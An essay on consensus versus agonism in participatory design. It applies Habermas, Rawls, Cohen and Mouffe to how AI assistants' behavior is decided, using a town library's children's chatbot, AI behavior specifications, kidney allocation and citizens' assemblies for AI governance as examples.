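# Consensus and agonism in participatory design, and the choice between them for AI systems

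## Participatory design and the points at which AI behavior is decided

Participatory design is the practice of designing a system with the people who will use it or live with its effects. It began with computers in Scandinavian workplaces in the early 1970s, and designers have since applied it to buildings, public services and artificial intelligence. It differs from user-centered design, in which a designer may study users closely but then make the decisions without them. Robertson and Simonsen (2012), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Contemporary Participatory Design*, distinguish the two by who defines the participation, since participatory designers try to make users full partners throughout a project. For that to work, designers have to learn about the users' daily practice, and users have to learn what the technology could do.

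Partners can still want incompatible things. One tradition of participatory design has participants work toward agreement. Another, which draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, keeps their disagreement visible and treats the finished design as still open to challenge. The choice has practical consequences for AI systems, because millions of people who disagree about God, politics and how to raise children may use the same model, and somebody has to decide how it responds to them.

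### From the shop floor to the city

The founding projects sided with workers. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on the computer systems that managers were using to plan and control its members' work. Ehn, a researcher on the Swedish projects that followed, explains in *Scandinavian Design* that the first plan copied the methods of management consultants and produced findings the union could not use. So the researchers swapped roles with the local unions, whose members chose the problems, met at least twice a week, and called on the researchers for help. Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, mention that a planning system at one factory in the project turned out to be built in a way that would inevitably lead to more overtime. The best-known result was a set of "data agreements", a local one in 1974 and a national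 one in April 1975. The national agreement required managers to inform shop stewards about new systems before putting decisions into effect, in language a nonspecialist could follow, and to give them access to the documentation.

In Sweden, Ehn and his colleagues rejected what they called the harmony view, on which conflicts in an organization come from misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. A dispute at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro supported their position. Management was preparing a system that would split repairs into steps as small as removing a washer and bolt, and time each one. Union representatives sat on management's project groups, but how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda. In March 1976 the union set up its own 14-member investigation, which concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides had agreed on its design and use. Management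 officially accepted this, and repair workers drew up an alternative in which everyone would learn the whole repair cycle and teams would plan their own work. But Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977, which obliged employers to negotiate before major changes, left the decision with them if the talks failed. Unions also did not represent everyone. In the celebrated UTOPIA project (1981–84), researchers and graphic workers designed newspaper layout tools with paper mock-ups. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) criticizes the project for backing those craftsmen at the expense of women and unskilled men in the same trade.

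As the unions weakened, the political side of the field faded, and Bødker and Kyng complain that many projects now avoid conflict. Meanwhile, the work moved from the workplace to the public sphere, a shift that Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren (2010) describe in *Participatory design and "democratizing innovation"*, including their own experiments in Malmö. Dalsgaard (2010), in *Challenges of participation in large-scale public projects*, follows a new municipal library in Aarhus, part of a €200 million development whose steering group had a political mandate to make participation central. A city has public hearings and objection procedures, but it doesn't have two organized parties negotiating with each other, and its residents can't strike. Huybrechts, Benesch and Geib (2017), in *Institutioning*, add that researchers absorbed in neighborhood projects lost sight of the institutions that framed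 those projects. This concern has grown with the technology. Smith, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Participatory Design*, count the dominance of a few very large companies among the field's main difficulties.

### A library whose residents disagree

A town library might offer an AI assistant on its website and on the terminals in its children's room. The library would rent the underlying model from a large AI company and could add its own instructions. In the first week, a nine-year-old might ask where babies come from, a seven-year-old might ask whether her grandfather is in heaven, and a twelve-year-old boy might ask whether it is a sin to like other boys.

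Residents see some of the replies and disagree about them. Some want the full answer, in which the assistant replies plainly and at the child's level, as a good children's encyclopedia would. Others want the referral, in which it says the question is one for the family and points the child to a parent. A smaller number favor the short answer, which gives a sentence or two of fact and then suggests asking a parent or a librarian. The groups change with the topic. Some religious parents are content with full answers about biology but furious when the assistant presents their faith as something "some people believe", while some secular parents would object to any other wording. The librarians are used to helping with whatever a child asks, but the children themselves have no vote.

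### What it would mean for the town to agree

Suppose the library gathers 100 residents and 88 of them back a draft policy. They have reached consensus under some definitions but not others.

If consensus means unanimity, they have not reached it. *Overcoming Challenges*, guidance from the standards organization The Open Group, warns that unanimity can result from coercion, eloquence or impatience with the debate. The Open Group may instead use "unanimity minus two", under which a proposal passes with up to two dissenters. This rule treats consensus as a high vote share. The 88 would fail it but pass a test set at 80 percent, so somebody has to choose the threshold before the count.

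Consensus can also mean a compromise that nobody blocks. Hill's *Paragraph on "Consensus"* (2015) describes this practice at the United Nations, where the chair proposes to approve a text and it passes "by consensus" if nobody formally objects. Under this rule, a draft would pass despite twelve unhappy residents if they kept quiet. International standards bodies use a more demanding definition, which Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) reproduces. It requires that no important interest group still opposes the text on a matter of substance, and that the process tried to take every party's views into account and reconcile the arguments. The draft might pass if the twelve are scattered individuals, but it probably should not if they are nearly all the families of one congregation and they keep objecting. The definition doesn't specify who decides which interests are important.

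Reasoned agreement, by contrast, requires people to assent because they have heard the arguments and accept the policy on its merits. Eighty-eight votes can't establish that, since thirty of them may have come from people who wanted to go home. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses a standard between this sense and the previous one. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) contrasts its "rough consensus" with majority rule and explains that participants hum instead of voting. Resnick says a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every one. By this standard, the group would have to answer the congregation's objection but would not have to accept it.

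### Aggregation, deliberation and agonism

Aggregation combines individual preferences into one result by a rule such as voting or averaging. It takes the preferences as people report them and requires no conversation, so it works for very large groups. The choice of rule can matter as much as the preferences do. Suppose 40 of the 100 residents rank the full answer first, the short answer second and the referral last; 35 rank the referral first, then the short answer, then the full answer; and 25 rank the short answer first, then the referral, then the full answer. These same rankings produce a different winner under each of three rules. If the policy with the most first choices wins, the town gets the full answer. If the top two go to a runoff, the referral beats the full answer by 60 to 40. If each policy is compared with each of the others, the short answer wins, beating the full answer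 by 60 to 40 and the referral by 65 to 35.

People who deliberate exchange reasons before they decide, and some may change their minds. Deliberative democracy is the view that decisions are legitimate when they result from free and equal reasoning among the people they affect. At the library, a father who says that his faith forbids the full answer has offered a reason that moves his fellow believers. In deliberation he would look for a reason that his neighbors could weigh too, perhaps that a machine can't see how a child is taking the news. A librarian might reply that some children have nobody at home they dare ask. The residents may still vote at the end, but on this view the vote gets its authority from the reasoning that came before it.

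Agonism assumes that some of the conflict will remain however long people talk. Mouffe uses "antagonism" for conflict between enemies who deny each other's legitimacy, and "agonism" for conflict between adversaries who oppose each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Under an agonistic approach, the town would still adopt a policy, but it would treat the policy as one side's temporary victory, keep the losing positions visible and give the losers a way to challenge it again. Björgvinsson and colleagues brought the idea into participatory design when they contrasted "agonistic public spaces" with consensual decision-making.

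### Where someone decides what the assistant answers

This argument can take place at several points in an AI system, and different people are in charge at each. The behavior specification is the point furthest from the town. It is a written description of how a model should act, which the developer uses to train or judge the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's instructions rank first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then the user's. Developers and users can't override hard rules. Most of the other rules are defaults, which apply unless someone instructs the model otherwise. For example, a user can generally override a low-ranking default by asking the model to insult him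 for fun, but he can't get help with a bomb. OpenAI lists its extra safeguards for users under 18 with the hard rules, so if a library rented this model, part of its dispute would be settled before the residents met.

The developer then has to get the behavior into the model, and one way is to use human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training pushes the model toward the sort of answer they preferred. Even with guidelines, a rater choosing between two replies to a child's question about heaven will inevitably bring some view of her own. The developer also uses the specification at this stage. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but speaks only for himself, considers the constitution's use in creating and grading training data more important than its use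 as instructions to the model.

The next point is the deploying organization's instructions, which the model receives before each conversation. The library controls these, within the developer's hard rules. It can tell the assistant to give the short answer to anyone using the children's room, and it can rewrite that instruction in an afternoon. The user's settings rank below these instructions. OpenAI mentions custom instructions and memory; a library might let parents attach a preference to a child's card. Settings let two households get different answers, which resolves some of the disagreement. But people can still disagree about whether the twelve-year-old or his mother controls the setting, and settings can't determine the default answer at a shared terminal where nobody has logged in.

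The interface is easy to overlook because changing it doesn't require changing the model. The screen could show a button that calls a librarian, a note that families in the town see the matter differently, or two answers side by side. The last decision point is the procedure for complaint and revision, which sets who may object, who must reply, and what it takes to reopen the policy. OpenAI takes public feedback on the Model Spec, including through organized public input exercises, and has changed the text in response. Anyone on its staff may propose an edit, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version.

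How much influence people have therefore depends heavily on where they take part. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, measure this influence with Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation. On the bottom rungs people have no say, in the middle officials consult them without giving their views much weight, and at the top they share or hold the power to decide. A resident who sends OpenAI a comment is somewhere in the middle. If she had a binding vote on the instructions for the library's assistant, she would be near the top, but on a much smaller question. Maas and Moreno Inglés also argue that real control would include being able to refuse a system's development, which participants in AI projects often can't do, although the town could at least decide not to have an assistant.

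### From an agreed text to actual behavior

Even a text that everyone accepts does not fully determine what a model does. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the latest version of the text, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

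That last problem is hard to spot because the model looks as if it has learned the rule during training. OpenAI writes that its training techniques help with the problem but do not fully solve it. To track the gap between text and behavior, the company has published test scenarios for as many of the Model Spec's assertions as it could cover, with a few scenarios for each. It reports that newer models comply better than older ones, although a small part of the difference comes from judging the older models by more recent policies.

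The library writes instructions for a model it rents and does not train, so these difficulties affect it indirectly, through that model. They are still a reason for caution about a likely plan, in which residents approve answers to twenty sample questions and then consider the assistant's behavior settled. The assistant may handle those twenty as agreed but respond differently when a child words one of them oddly or asks it in the middle of a conversation about something else. Somebody would have to test it on a few hundred other questions, and again whenever the company replaces the model.

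## The case for seeking agreement

Twelve of the library's 100 residents voted against the draft policy, but the assistant will still follow it when answering their children. Anyone who recommends seeking agreement has to explain why those twelve should go along with the policy. Being outnumbered gives them a reason to give in, but it doesn't make the policy legitimate to them. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas, John Rawls and Joshua Cohen each tried to explain what makes a decision legitimate to the people who opposed it.

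### Habermas's rules for a fair discussion

People usually rely on shared understandings that nobody examines. When one breaks down, they can stop and give each other reasons. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this kind of talk, in which people aim at an agreement that everyone accepts because of the reasons. Finlayson and Rees, in *Jürgen Habermas*, set out the rules that he thinks discourse presupposes. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion may stop anyone from using these rights. If people keep to the rules, they can be moved only by the "unforced force of the better argument", as Habermas calls it.

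Because residents have the right to question any assertion, they may challenge the agenda and the rules of the meeting as well as the proposed policy. "We are here to discuss these twenty sample questions" is an assertion, and so is "we should vote at nine". At the library, a mother might ask why everyone is discussing how the assistant should talk about heaven when nobody has asked whether a children's room needs an assistant. If the chair rules her out of order, any agreement the meeting then reaches fails Habermas's test, even if it is unanimous.

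Habermas moves from these rules to two principles. Under the discourse principle, (D), a norm is valid only if everyone it affects approves or could approve of it as a participant in such a discussion. Under the universalization principle, (U), they must be able to accept the foreseeable effects on everyone's interests if everybody follows the norm, and must prefer those effects to those of any known alternative. Consensus here means agreement that is both unanimous and reasoned. Habermas hoped to derive (U) from the rules of discourse plus a minimal idea of what justifying a norm involves, and then to infer (D) from (U), but Finlayson and Rees report that he never made the second step clear. So someone could accept every rule of fair argument and still deny that agreement is what makes a norm valid.

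Habermas (1998) argues that people whose lives aren't fairly similar each have to test a norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. Kant thought that one person could test a norm alone, roughly by working out what everybody could accept. Habermas replies that this assumes people can imagine themselves into everyone else's situation, which they can't do when their lives differ too much. A secular librarian, for example, may try hard to imagine what a devout family could accept and still get it wrong, perhaps by supposing that "some people believe" is a neutral phrase.

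Habermas expects voters and parties to go on disagreeing in everyday politics. He accepts majority decisions, and compromise where interests simply conflict. But he wants people to share a background agreement on a constitution under which they make their own laws, and to argue in public as if reasons could change the result. Mouffe denies that even this agreement can be free of power and exclusion.

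### One rule, held for different reasons

Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people who reason freely and in good faith still end up with different religions and philosophies, because the evidence is hard to weigh and they have had different experiences. A state that based its basic principles on any one of these doctrines would have to force it on everyone else. Rawls proposed an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens reach reasoned agreement on political principles but each group supports them for reasons drawn from its own beliefs.

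He contrasted this with a truce. When Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other because neither could win, either side had reason to stop once it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because each group has its own reasons to accept the principles. Suppose the town adopts a rule that the assistant never tells a child that a religion is true or false. A believer might accept it because she believes that teaching the faith is a job for her and her congregation, and an atheist might accept it because he wants his daughter to work the question out for herself. If the congregation became the majority, the believer would still have that reason to keep the rule.

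Rawls meant overlapping consensus for constitutions and matters of basic justice, so applying it to a library's chatbot stretches the idea. It also covers only the doctrines he called reasonable, whose holders offer fair terms to people with other beliefs. And some disputes may have no overlap. When a twelve-year-old boy asks the chatbot whether it is a sin to like other boys, some parents believe he must hear that it is, while others believe that even a tactful silence would hurt him. If the rule were to say nothing about religion, the second group would think they had lost.

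### What the majority owes the people it outvotes

Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, explicitly connects authority to discussion. He describes an ideal procedure in which free and equal participants offer reasons for and against proposals and try to reach an agreement that all find persuasive. An outcome is legitimate if people could have agreed to it under those conditions. He also writes, in a passage quoted in Peter's *Deliberative Democracy*, that citizens regard their basic institutions as legitimate to the extent that these provide a framework for free public deliberation.

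Cohen knew that people might reason well and still not agree, in which case they vote. The father from the congregation might then lose, but before the vote he could raise any objection, and the others had to answer it with reasons he could weigh for himself. If he ignores the result, he gives his own judgment an authority he would not grant to any of his neighbors. He can also reopen the question when he has a new argument. The philosopher Cristina Lafont bases the duty to comply on authorship, since people should be able to see themselves as authors of the laws they live under. All this gives the father a reason to comply with the policy even if he still thinks it is wrong.

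The argument depends heavily on what counts as a reason he could weigh. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson require people to justify a decision in terms that everyone bound by it can understand, and they rule out appeals to the authority of revelation alone. That seems fair to the secular residents, who would otherwise have to live under somebody else's scripture. But it makes the father translate his religious reason into a different one, while the librarian can give hers in her own words. A believer whose real reason never came up may not feel much like an author of the result.

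Cohen concedes that discussion cannot do this where power is very unequal. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) reproduces a passage on exit. A party that loses little by walking away from a decision it dislikes has little reason to argue with the others as equals. The example is a firm that can move its investment elsewhere and so need not reason with its workers about labor standards. The company that rents out the library's model is in a similar position, because it can refuse to change a hard rule, whatever the town's arguments, and lose only one small customer.

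### Deadlines, compliance and permanent minorities

Designers usually give more practical reasons for seeking agreement. They have to ship a system, and the assistant will give some answer to the next child who asks about heaven. If the residents can't settle the library's instructions, the developer's defaults will determine that answer. Even a partial agreement lets the town's own rule apply instead.

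People are also more likely to carry out what they helped settle. Robertson and Simonsen write that when people who know the work take part in a design, they are more likely to accept the result and keep it going, because they know most about what it has to do and must make it work. At the library, these people are the staff. A librarian who thinks the referral is cruel can answer the child herself, and a vote of the residents would not stop her. Robertson and Simonsen present this as practitioners' knowledge and give no measurements for it.

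Agreement can also protect people who would lose every vote. If the twelve dissenters are the families of one congregation, a majority can outvote them without ever talking to them. The standards bodies' definition of consensus lets an important group's objection hold up the text, so the other residents would have to find out what the families could accept. The families might accept full answers about religion if the assistant also suggested talking to a parent, and the other residents would give up little by agreeing to that.

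The same rule gives leverage to anyone who holds out, including people who like things as they are. Refusing to agree protects a weak group best when nothing happens until everyone is satisfied, but here the assistant keeps running with the developer's defaults in the meantime. Residents who like those defaults can therefore keep them by withholding agreement, while a congregation that dislikes them gains little by blocking the alternatives.

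### Villages that already decided together

Designers normally choose how the participants will make decisions. In *Community Consensus*, Winschiers-Theophilus, Bidwell and Blake (2012) describe a project in which the participants had their own way of making decisions and the designers had to learn it. The project began in 2008 and brought together about 20 Herero villagers at two sites in eastern Namibia and eight designers, four of them from the capital and two from Europe. They set out to build software for the villages' traditional knowledge, because migration and modernization were keeping it from being passed from one generation to the next. Many of the villagers had never used a cell phone or a computer.

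The designers drew on *Ubuntu*, the idea, common in sub-Saharan Africa, that a person is a person through other people. In many rural communities, this idea accompanies a practice of making decisions through long discussion. The Congolese theologian Bénézet Bujo, whom they quote, describes meetings in which people share experiences, go over the history of the clan and consider the interests of the living and the dead. They continue until they reach consensus, here meaning that the whole group agrees.

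Design methods that seem neutral in Copenhagen did not suit the villages. Winschiers-Theophilus had already found in Namibia that brainstorming and similar workshop exercises clashed with people's social habits. In a hierarchical community, people of lower rank are not expected to give their opinions in public or to people who aren't their peers. So before each session the designers first told the elder, who was used to leading discussions to a joint decision, and only then told others. One designer, who came from the villages and translated, was young by the elders' standards, so he listened and did not question them or take the initiative. Younger and female designers took the quiet roles that the villagers expected of them, however experienced they were.

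The villagers chose who would evaluate the prototypes. The evaluators worked in groups, which led to discussions that the designers think would not have happened in individual sessions. The villagers also kept departing from the designers' schedules and aims, which Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues call "being participated". They found the loss of control uncomfortable, and later something of a relief.

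An earlier project had taught the researchers how much outsiders could miss. They had tested a farming program that showed the logical steps behind its advice, but the farmers weren't interested in the steps. They wanted to know which of their acquaintances had followed the advice. A designer working alone would probably have missed this and improved the diagrams of the steps instead.

The villages' procedure is hard to reconcile with Habermas's, which gives everyone an equal right to question any assertion, because a young man there could not question an elder. Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues admit that such expectations look unjust to people from egalitarian societies, but they reply that imposing a foreign idea of democracy on a community also denies it participation. That is a good reason for outsiders to be careful, but we still don't know what the young man would have said. The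 researchers also don't follow any dispute over the software to its settlement, so the case is better evidence that designers can work within a community's own way of agreeing than that such agreement resolves conflict.

They openly acknowledge the drawbacks. Concrete results came slowly, which frustrated both sides. Some designers felt they were wasting time in the field. The team held back its own ideas to avoid preempting the villagers', which confused people who had expected a finished system. The designers also remained unsure whether the villagers saw the software as their own.

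### Who gets a kidney

The American system for allocating donated kidneys is a harder test, because a kidney given to one patient can't go to another. A formula ranks the patients on the waiting list, and in the early 2000s it ranked them mostly by how long they had waited. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how that formula was replaced, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) opens with the change as an example of public deliberation about an algorithm.

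Many transplant specialists wanted each kidney to add as many years of life as possible. A committee of the national transplant network therefore worked on a formula that would rank patients by how much longer they could expect to live with a transplant than without one. The network presented the idea at a public forum in Dallas in 2007. The formula would have favored younger patients, and older patients objected. One complaint, mentioned by Tessler and colleagues, was that it penalized people for healthy living, because a man who had looked after himself and delayed kidney failure until his late fifties would rank behind a 30-year-old. Others raised concerns about the urgency of individual cases and the treatment of different demographic groups.

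The committee dropped that formula and in 2011 suggested another, which would have offered about four-fifths of kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. That plan also failed, after federal civil rights officials raised the law against age discrimination. The network's board approved a third version in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. The best fifth of kidneys now go first to the fifth of adult patients with the longest predicted survival after a transplant. For most other patients, waiting time still counts heavily, but it now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if a doctor took years to put that patient on the list. That change mattered especially to Black patients, who had often joined the list late.

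Tessler and colleagues report that the new formula weighs ten variables and that doctors and patient groups widely praised it. They say the process took 20 years, but Robinson dates it from 2004 to 2014, so ten years is the better figure. Even ten years is a long time when thousands of people on the list die every year.

The case supports Cohen's view in one important respect. People who would have lost under the first formula gave reasons against it, and the committee changed it. Those who wanted to maximize years of life got part of what they wanted, and those who wanted to reward waiting kept most of the rest. But this was consensus in the weaker sense of a compromise that the main groups could tolerate, and a board adopted it by vote. The better argument was also not the only reason for the change. A plan open to challenge under civil rights law is at risk even if its supporters remain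 unconvinced, and older patients might have had less success without that law.

### Citizens' assemblies for AI

Several deliberative democrats now want to use citizens' assemblies to govern AI. These assemblies are made up of people chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has been among the most persistent advocates. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for this approach in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

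In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes a staged process that ends in a global citizens' assembly. She thinks a global process held in person would be best if there were several years to spare, but she fears there aren't. In the first stage, AI companies would therefore use their own chatbots, some of which now reach around a billion people a month, to ask the public what it wants from AI, what AI should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft within months. In the second stage, people would deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the text. She suggests that the United Nations convene it.

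She aims for consensus in the sense of a high share of support, with a text that most people in the world would find acceptable. She would also break the results down by region to keep real differences visible, such as between a Western emphasis on individual privacy and the greater weight that people in Africa and India often give to development and control over their own data.

Landemore can point to precedents for the scale. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, and in 2022 Meta ran online deliberations among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But Anthropic's users talked only to a machine, so they did not deliberate, and neither exercise gave the public authority over a behavior specification. Landemore complains that Anthropic wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 with a small internal team, some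 outside experts and the model itself, and she asks the company to open the next revision to the public. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) similarly proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" for such documents.

Landemore concedes that people who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, so the first draft would have limited legitimacy. Models that summarize the answers could also distort them. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* in which the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in any of 88 countries. Some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on earth. It is also hard to see how a model turns millions of answers into one text. The result would not be enforceable in court. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights,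 which governments break all the time, though doing so damages their reputations somewhat.

A month later she took up a narrower question, how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. All the hunters would rather catch the stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he thinks the others are about to leave. They need assurance that everyone is staying, which takes verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators hired by the companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and states. Their argument requires that no side prefers racing to slowing down together. A government that expects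 a lasting advantage from getting ahead would have a reason to keep racing even if it trusted everyone else to slow down.

### Time, numbers and everyone who wasn't there

Deliberation is slow and reaches few people at a time. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that France's citizens' convention on climate had 150 members and met over seven weekends. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), such bodies usually have tens or hundreds of members. Tessler and colleagues explain the problem using political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", which holds that political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are very hard to achieve together. A referendum provides equality and participation, while an assembly provides equality and deliberation for a small group. An open online forum may have many people and some real discussion, but organized interests can dominate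 it. Tessler and colleagues hope that AI mediators can ease this conflict. One such mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground in seconds.

Some advocates see the slowness as an advantage. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* describes deliberation as a way to slow things down just enough to reach legitimate decisions. Deliberation suits some decisions better than others. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies set out a society's values and the risks it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted within them. Experts would diagnose technical failures, and officials would handle emergencies within limits an assembly had set in advance. In the town, residents could decide in the spring how the assistant should talk about religion and review a sample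 of its answers in the autumn. A librarian would switch it off at once if it started giving children dangerous medical advice.

The small numbers also cause a more serious problem, because the argument for why losers should comply was about people who took part. Lafont, herself a deliberative democrat, raises this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that the members of an assembly may learn a lot and change their minds, but everyone else has heard none of the discussion, so asking them to accept the result is asking for blind deference. Landemore's referendums partly answer this, since they would put the question to people outside the assembly. However well the library's 100 residents argued, they too would have to explain the policy to a few thousand neighbors who weren't there, and be willing to change it if the neighbors had better arguments.

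## Mouffe's case for agonism and the objections to it

Lafont's objection to citizens' assemblies assumes that good arguments could, in principle, win over people who didn't take part. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, denies that they could do so on the most important political questions. She was writing when far-right parties were gaining ground in many European countries and more and more voters felt that the traditional parties had stopped looking after them. She wanted liberal democracy to survive, and she thought its two leading theories were making its troubles worse. *The Democratic Paradox*, a book she published the same year, makes the same case at greater length.

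### Against counting votes as well

Mouffe is famous as a critic of consensus, but she also rejects aggregation. She traces that idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in the 1940s defined democracy as a system in which voters accept or reject their leaders at competitive elections. His successors assumed that people vote from self-interest and that too much participation would upset the system. Mouffe replies that this view discouraged people from taking part in public life and did not bring the stability it promised. In *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, a later interview, she says she has more sympathy with deliberation than with aggregation. An agonist therefore can't advise the library to settle the matter just by counting 88 votes against 12.

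Mouffe objects that both theories start from separate individuals, who either calculate their interests or exchange reasons. She thinks people become attached to democracy through shared practices and passions. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she uses "passions" to mean the common feelings that bind people into a "we" facing a "they", not private emotions. The father at the library meeting is there as a member of his congregation, so if the others ask him for a reason that anyone could weigh, they are asking him to leave out most of what brought him.

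Mouffe also draws on a dispute between her two main opponents, Rawls and Habermas. Rawls wanted political principles that didn't depend on any disputed philosophy, but Habermas objected that Rawls's idea of a reasonable person already contained one. Rawls objected in turn to the purely procedural test Habermas wanted, because nobody can design a procedure without some view of what it should produce. Mouffe thinks both objections are right and concludes that no part of politics is free of disputes about values, even the part that deals with justice and basic principles. But the failure of two attempts to keep part of politics free of these disputes doesn't prove that every attempt would fail, so she needs a more general argument.

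Part of Mouffe's case for agonism concerns liberal democracy, which combines individual rights with rule by the people. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, explains the "paradox" in the title of Mouffe's book. Rights limit what the people may decide, so no arrangement can fully satisfy both principles. For example, a town's wish to set its own policy can conflict with a family's wish to bring up its child as it sees fit. Any balance between the two principles is one interpretation among several, and people who prefer another may legitimately challenge it.

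### Power before the meeting starts

Mouffe distinguishes "the political", the antagonism that can break out in any human relationship, from "politics", the practices and institutions with which people try to create some order despite it. By antagonism she means conflict that has no rational solution. She concedes that many conflicts do have one. A dispute about a library's opening hours probably does. Properly political conflicts require a choice that reason alone can't make, and she calls such a choice "undecidable".

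Mouffe thinks such conflicts persist because of how groups form. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that a word like "mother" has meaning only in relation to other words, such as "father" and "daughter". Mouffe applies this to political identities and argues that there can be no "us" without a "them". The two sides need not hate each other, but under some conditions they may come to.

Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau, with whom she wrote *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), argued that power shapes who the parties are and what they want. If power were only something that one party uses on another, as people usually think, a well-run meeting could keep it out. But nobody in town belonged to a party of the referral before the library rented its assistant. The company's product, the library's decision to ask residents about answers, and the three options on the ballot created that group.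 A chair who gives everyone equal time does not undo this, because it happened before the meeting began.

Mouffe uses "hegemony" to mean an order that power relations have established and that has come to look natural. Such an order always excludes something, and she stresses that what it excludes can return. She likes this idea partly because it contradicts Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative.

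### Why she calls the obstacles conceptual

Habermas knows that real discussions fall short of his rules, but he attributes this to the practical limits of social life. Mouffe calls free and unconstrained deliberation by everyone a "conceptual impossibility" and bases the claim on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein pointed out that people who accept the same definition can still apply it differently. To communicate, they must also agree in their judgments, and that agreement comes from a shared way of living. Suppose the residents adopt a rule that the assistant must speak respectfully about religion. The rule works only if they already agree, more or less, on what respectful speech sounds like. They could add a definition, but they would then have to agree on how to apply it.

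If this is right, no procedure is neutral, since each one depends on the habits of the people who can follow it. Mouffe adds that anyone who wants an impartial discussion has to regard people's particular ways of life as obstacles to it, even though nobody could discuss anything without them. She borrows Wittgenstein's image of smooth ice, where conditions are ideal because there is no friction, but walking is impossible for the same reason. Wittgenstein also thought that when two ways of life conflict over a principle, people eventually run out of reasons and resort to persuasion.

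The point about procedures seems sound, but it does not show that such disagreements must last. Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, draws on Wittgenstein to explain how people from different ways of life come to understand each other. When someone says something and gets a response he didn't expect, he revises his idea of the other person and tries again. A librarian who thinks "some people believe" is a neutral phrase can learn in this way that it isn't. Knops considers this the same process as Habermas's deliberation. However, people can learn to predict an objection without accepting it. The librarian may know exactly why the family is angry and still prefer the phrase. Wittgenstein's remarks leave open whether the two would ever agree.

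Mouffe concludes that every consensus is the temporary result of a "provisional hegemony" and always excludes something. Somebody has to end the discussion, and whoever does so chooses one possibility over others. She wants them to take responsibility for that choice and not claim that reason or morality required it. This is hard to deny, but a decision can exclude options without excluding people. If all 100 residents freely came to prefer the short answer, the other two policies would be rejected without any resident losing. To show that some person must always lose, Mouffe has to rely on her claim that groups define themselves against others, which Fossen notes is stronger than saying they exist alongside others. Knops suggests a more modest version, in which people presume that an actual agreement has left someone out unless evidence shows otherwise. The town could act on that presumption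 without settling whether Mouffe's theory of identity is right.

### Adversaries, and people outside the contest

Even if politics always involves an "us" and a "them", democracy can turn enemies into adversaries, who accept each other's right to argue. Mouffe says adversaries are more than competitors because their conflict has no rational solution. Adversaries sometimes change their minds, but she compares this to a conversion, like a scientist's move to a new paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's account. They can also compromise, which she regards as a pause in their conflict.

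Adversaries need something in common, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". They share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean and how to practise them. Ideally, they fight over whole conceptions of citizenship, such as the liberal-conservative and the social-democratic. In the interview, Mouffe states the principles as liberty and equality for all, and adds that people will also disagree about who counts as "all". In the library's case, they might well disagree about whether "all" includes a nine-year-old.

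Mouffe's agonism leaves plenty of room for institutions and decisions. She wants political parties with real differences, so that citizens have a choice. She criticizes the Indignados, the movement that occupied Spanish squares in 2011, for opposing votes in their assemblies because they thought voting would divide them.

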